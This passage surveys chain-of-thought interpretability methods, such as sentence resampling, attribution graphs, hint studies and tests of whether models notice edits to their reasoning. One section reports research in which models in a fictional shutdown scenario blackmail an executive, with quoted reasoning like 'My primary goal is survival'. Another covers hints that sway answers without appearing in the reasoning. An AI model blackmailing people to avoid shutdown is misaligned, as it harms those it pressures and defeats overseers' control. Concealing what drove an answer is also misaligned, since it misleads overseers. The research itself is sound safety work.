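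An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though. The model may have ignored the reasoning text, or it may have read the inserted mistake, corrected it and used the reasoning to reach the original answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a newer version of the filler test that replaces the whole chain with a single "..." because earlier work found repeated filler less reliable. The score is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Neither version can show which sentence the model needed, since both replace the whole chain at once. A chain of only dots is out-of-distribution, so the objection to placeholders in prompts applies here too.

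### Resampling one sentence at a time

To score individual sentences, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had the model write its own replacements.

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and have the model finish it 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence in place of the original.
2. Cut the chain just after the sentence and have the model finish it 100 times. These continuations all follow the original sentence.
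3. From the first group, discard the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two groups.

The second group for one sentence is also the first group for the next, so the method needs only about 100 continuations per sentence.

For step 3, Bogdan and colleagues counted a replacement as different if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median for their data, so about half of the replacements qualified. Their importance score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, Σ P × log(P / Q). P is the share of continuations that end in a given answer when a different sentence replaces the original, and Q is the share when the original stays.

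One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model first pursued 20. Its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal.

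The figures below are invented to show how the score for such a sentence works. They use base-2 logarithms.

| Continuations counted | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 | |
| Sentence resampled, all replacements | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.32 |
| Only replacements with a different meaning | 50 | 10 | 40 | 1.20 |
| Only those where the idea never returns | 40 | 1 | 39 | 2.10 |

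Half of the replacements in the second row restate the plan to convert to decimal, and 40 of the 50 continuations from these replacements reach 19, the same share as with the original sentence. Including them makes the sentence look much less important than it is. They are still useful as a paraphrase control, showing that the plan's exact wording makes no difference here.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, and the chains averaged 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps scored higher than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

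An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method gave calculations the highest scores and missed the importance of sentence 13 in the binary problem. A plan to convert to decimal can't improve an immediate answer, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Resampling gives the model time to carry out the plan before answering.

The same data can show how one sentence affects another. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. Bogdan and colleagues also used attention masking to hide individual sentences from later tokens, and measured the effect on later sentences. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement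 is expected because masking measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects, but the two methods aren't interchangeable.

Scores are noisy when few replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence. This is common for calculations, because the earlier text largely determines them. Suppose only five replacements differ and the true chance of answering 19 after such a replacement is 20%. About a third of the time, none of the five will end in 19, and about a quarter of the time, two or more will. Bogdan and colleagues warn about scores based on fewer than ten such replacements.

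The choice of problems also matters. If a model solves a problem every time, no matter what reasoning it writes, its answers can't show which sentences it used.

### When the model restates the idea

A model can drop an idea from one sentence and return to it ten sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure an idea's persistence by removing it repeatedly. After resampling a sentence, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they resample again from that point. The idea's resilience score is the number of rounds it survives.

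They also calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea doesn't appear in the replacement or anywhere after it. Of the 50 continuations with a different replacement, 10 return to the decimal conversion later, and 9 of those reach 19. Only one of the other 40 reaches 19. Excluding the 10 that return to the conversion raises the importance from 1.20 to 2.10, as the last row of the table shows.

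This correction can introduce its own bias, because the 40 continuations aren't a random sample of the 50. A model may be more likely to return to the conversion when it is checking its work carefully. Discarding those continuations then removes careful checking along with the idea, so the sentence's score reflects both effects.

Macar and colleagues used the method to study a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that the company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Before they excluded restated ideas, all types of sentence were about equally important. Once they did, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important, while statements such as "My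 primary goal is survival" scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. The statements about survival were also the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds.

Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements justify the decision after the fact rather than cause it, though they don't consider the evidence definitive. Every resampled chain still comes after the emails about the shutdown, so the model may respond to the threat without writing about its survival, which makes the result weaker evidence about the motive than about the sentences.

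### Resampled sentences compared with handwritten ones

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To compare the two, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail by expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns or suggesting alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model, or came from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

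The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The table shows how the text continued immediately after the insertion, for blackmail and mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, plan changed | Mathematics, no effect | Mathematics, plan changed |
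|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but hardly affected the final decision. The models probably returned to their earlier plans, so a tester who read only the next few sentences would overestimate the effect.

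Sentences from the same model in another context did no better than handwritten ones, which suggests that a sentence's fit with the preceding text matters more than who wrote it. But the resampled sentences also tended to be more specific, so some of the difference may come from their content. For example, the resampled "However, that's speculative" casts doubt on the idea just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to almost anything.

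For mathematics, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a comment on strategy does. A handwritten edit may therefore be good enough for studying a calculation but misleading for studying a decision.

The main disadvantage of resampling is that it takes a lot of computation. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens. If each continuation is half that length on average, scoring all 144 sentences of one chain means generating about 30 million tokens.

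### Following influence through intermediate steps

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) keeps the original response and uses far less computation. Its method, CAGE, addresses a problem with scoring a prompt by its direct effect on an answer. If the model has already copied a number from the prompt into its reasoning, removing the number from the prompt may hardly affect the final sentence.

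CAGE first scores the effect of every earlier sentence, in the prompt or the response, on each sentence the model wrote. Any attribution method can supply these scores. One of the five that Walker and Ewetz tested replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures the drop in the log-probability of the later text. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores leading to each sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

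Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning and then its answer. The first prompt sentence contributes 0.7 to the reasoning and the second contributes 0.3. The reasoning contributes 0.8 to the answer, and the second prompt sentence contributes 0.2 directly.

| Prompt sentence | Direct influence on the answer | Influence through the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
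| First | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.44 |

The direct scores give the first sentence no credit, although it has the larger total influence.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. With end-of-text replacement, direct scores covered 19% to 26% of the relevant sentences on average, depending on the model, while CAGE covered 42% to 44%. The gains were smaller with gradient methods, and CAGE did slightly worse in three of the 20 comparisons. The measure assumes that the model uses all the relevant sentences about equally, which nobody has checked.

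Another test removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat direct scoring in every reported comparison. The test replaced the removed sentences with end-of-text tokens, but any bias from this wouldn't explain CAGE's lead, because CAGE and direct scoring used the same underlying method in each comparison. With CAGE, substitutes from ReAGent's procedure did about as well as end-of-text tokens, even on this test.

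CAGE turns negative scores into zero, so it can leave out the influence of a sentence that steers the model away from a wrong answer. It also divides the scores so that they add up to 1, which hides their size. Effects of 0.002 and 0.001 become 0.67 and 0.33, as do effects of 2 and 1. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. Because CAGE never changes the response, it can't show what the model would have written without a given sentence.

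### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Part of a prompt can also affect an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, cut the chain off at every possible point, and had the model finish it 100 times from each one.

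The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less. Replacing any single sentence in such a chain would probably have little effect, even though the whole chain leads the model to the wrong answer.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues change the prompt and keep the response fixed. They gave two models descriptions of ethical disputes and asked whether the author was in the wrong. One version of each prompt added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search of 500 responses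 from each model found mentions of the suggestion in only four of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's.

To find where the suggestion changes the model's predictions, the researchers supply the same response under both prompts and compare next-token probabilities at every position. Fixing the response also avoids sampling noise. They then train a small network to adjust the activations halfway through the model so that the model's predictions under one prompt match those under the other. A gradient method scores how much the adjustment at each token contributes to the match.

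In Gemma, many of the high-scoring tokens were formatting. Of the tokens that indent a line by four spaces, 29.5% were in the top 5% of scores, as were 23.1% of double line breaks. The same was true of 29.5% of the occurrences of "wrong", a word that appears in the question. DeepSeek showed a different pattern, with high rates for "wrong" (34.1%), "user" (28.0%) and "author" (22.8%). Full stops and commas were among DeepSeek's most frequent high-scoring tokens, but only 5.3% of full stops and 4.3% of commas were in the top 5%, about the share expected by chance.

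Im and colleagues used activation patching to check these locations without the trained network. Copying the activations at the filler tokens and the question from one run to the other removed 16.2% of the difference between the two sets of predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens always removed much less. The researchers conclude that the models carry information about the suggestion at these tokens, and that this information affects the wording of the reasoning and sometimes the answer. However, more than 80% of the difference remained after patching, and the study covers only one kind of suggestion.

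If this interpretation is right, editing the visible reasoning can't fully remove a prompt's influence. A tester who replaces a sentence leaves the line break after it, and the model recalculates its activations at that line break from a prompt that still contains the suggestion.

### Whether models notice the replacement

All these edits put words into the model's output that it didn't write in that run. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might behave differently if it suspects tampering. The answer in a replacement test could then change because the model noticed the edit, and the tester would wrongly attribute the change to the sentence's meaning.

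Napa and colleagues asked recent reasoning models, both during the reasoning and afterwards, whether someone had changed their chains of thought. The models were only slightly successful at detecting changes and had trouble identifying what had changed. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own.

Asking a model about tampering may itself prompt it to say yes, so *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, August 2026) looks for unprompted reactions. While a model answers a simple factual question, a program replaces every "the" in the answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continues from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 openly available models, each on 10,100 combinations of question and substitute word. Three of these models then labelled all the replies, including their own, by majority vote, and a reply could have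 several labels.

| Reaction | Range across the 19 models |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent, repetitive or fixed on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

One model, asked for the capital of Australia, wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra". When models commented on the odd word, they usually attributed it to a typing error, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

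Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token it writes. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 on the natural-log scale. A rise of 0.54 makes a typical token about 42% less likely. The model with the largest rise commented on the odd word in only 13% of its replies, so a reply that doesn't mention the word may still have been affected by it. Part of the rise may reflect the incoherent text that followed the replacement, because Cetoli compared surprisal there with the average for a whole unaltered answer instead of the same point in one.

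Replacing every "the" with a random noun is much more disruptive than replacing one sentence in a chain of thought with a plausible alternative, so these rates probably overstate how often an ordinary test would derail a model. The benchmark also left out the largest models, used compressed versions of some of the others, and didn't always activate their reasoning modes.

Replacing a sentence with a paraphrase, as a control, can help separate the disruption caused by the replacement itself from the effect of changing the sentence's meaning, as long as the paraphrase comes from the same source as the main substitute.
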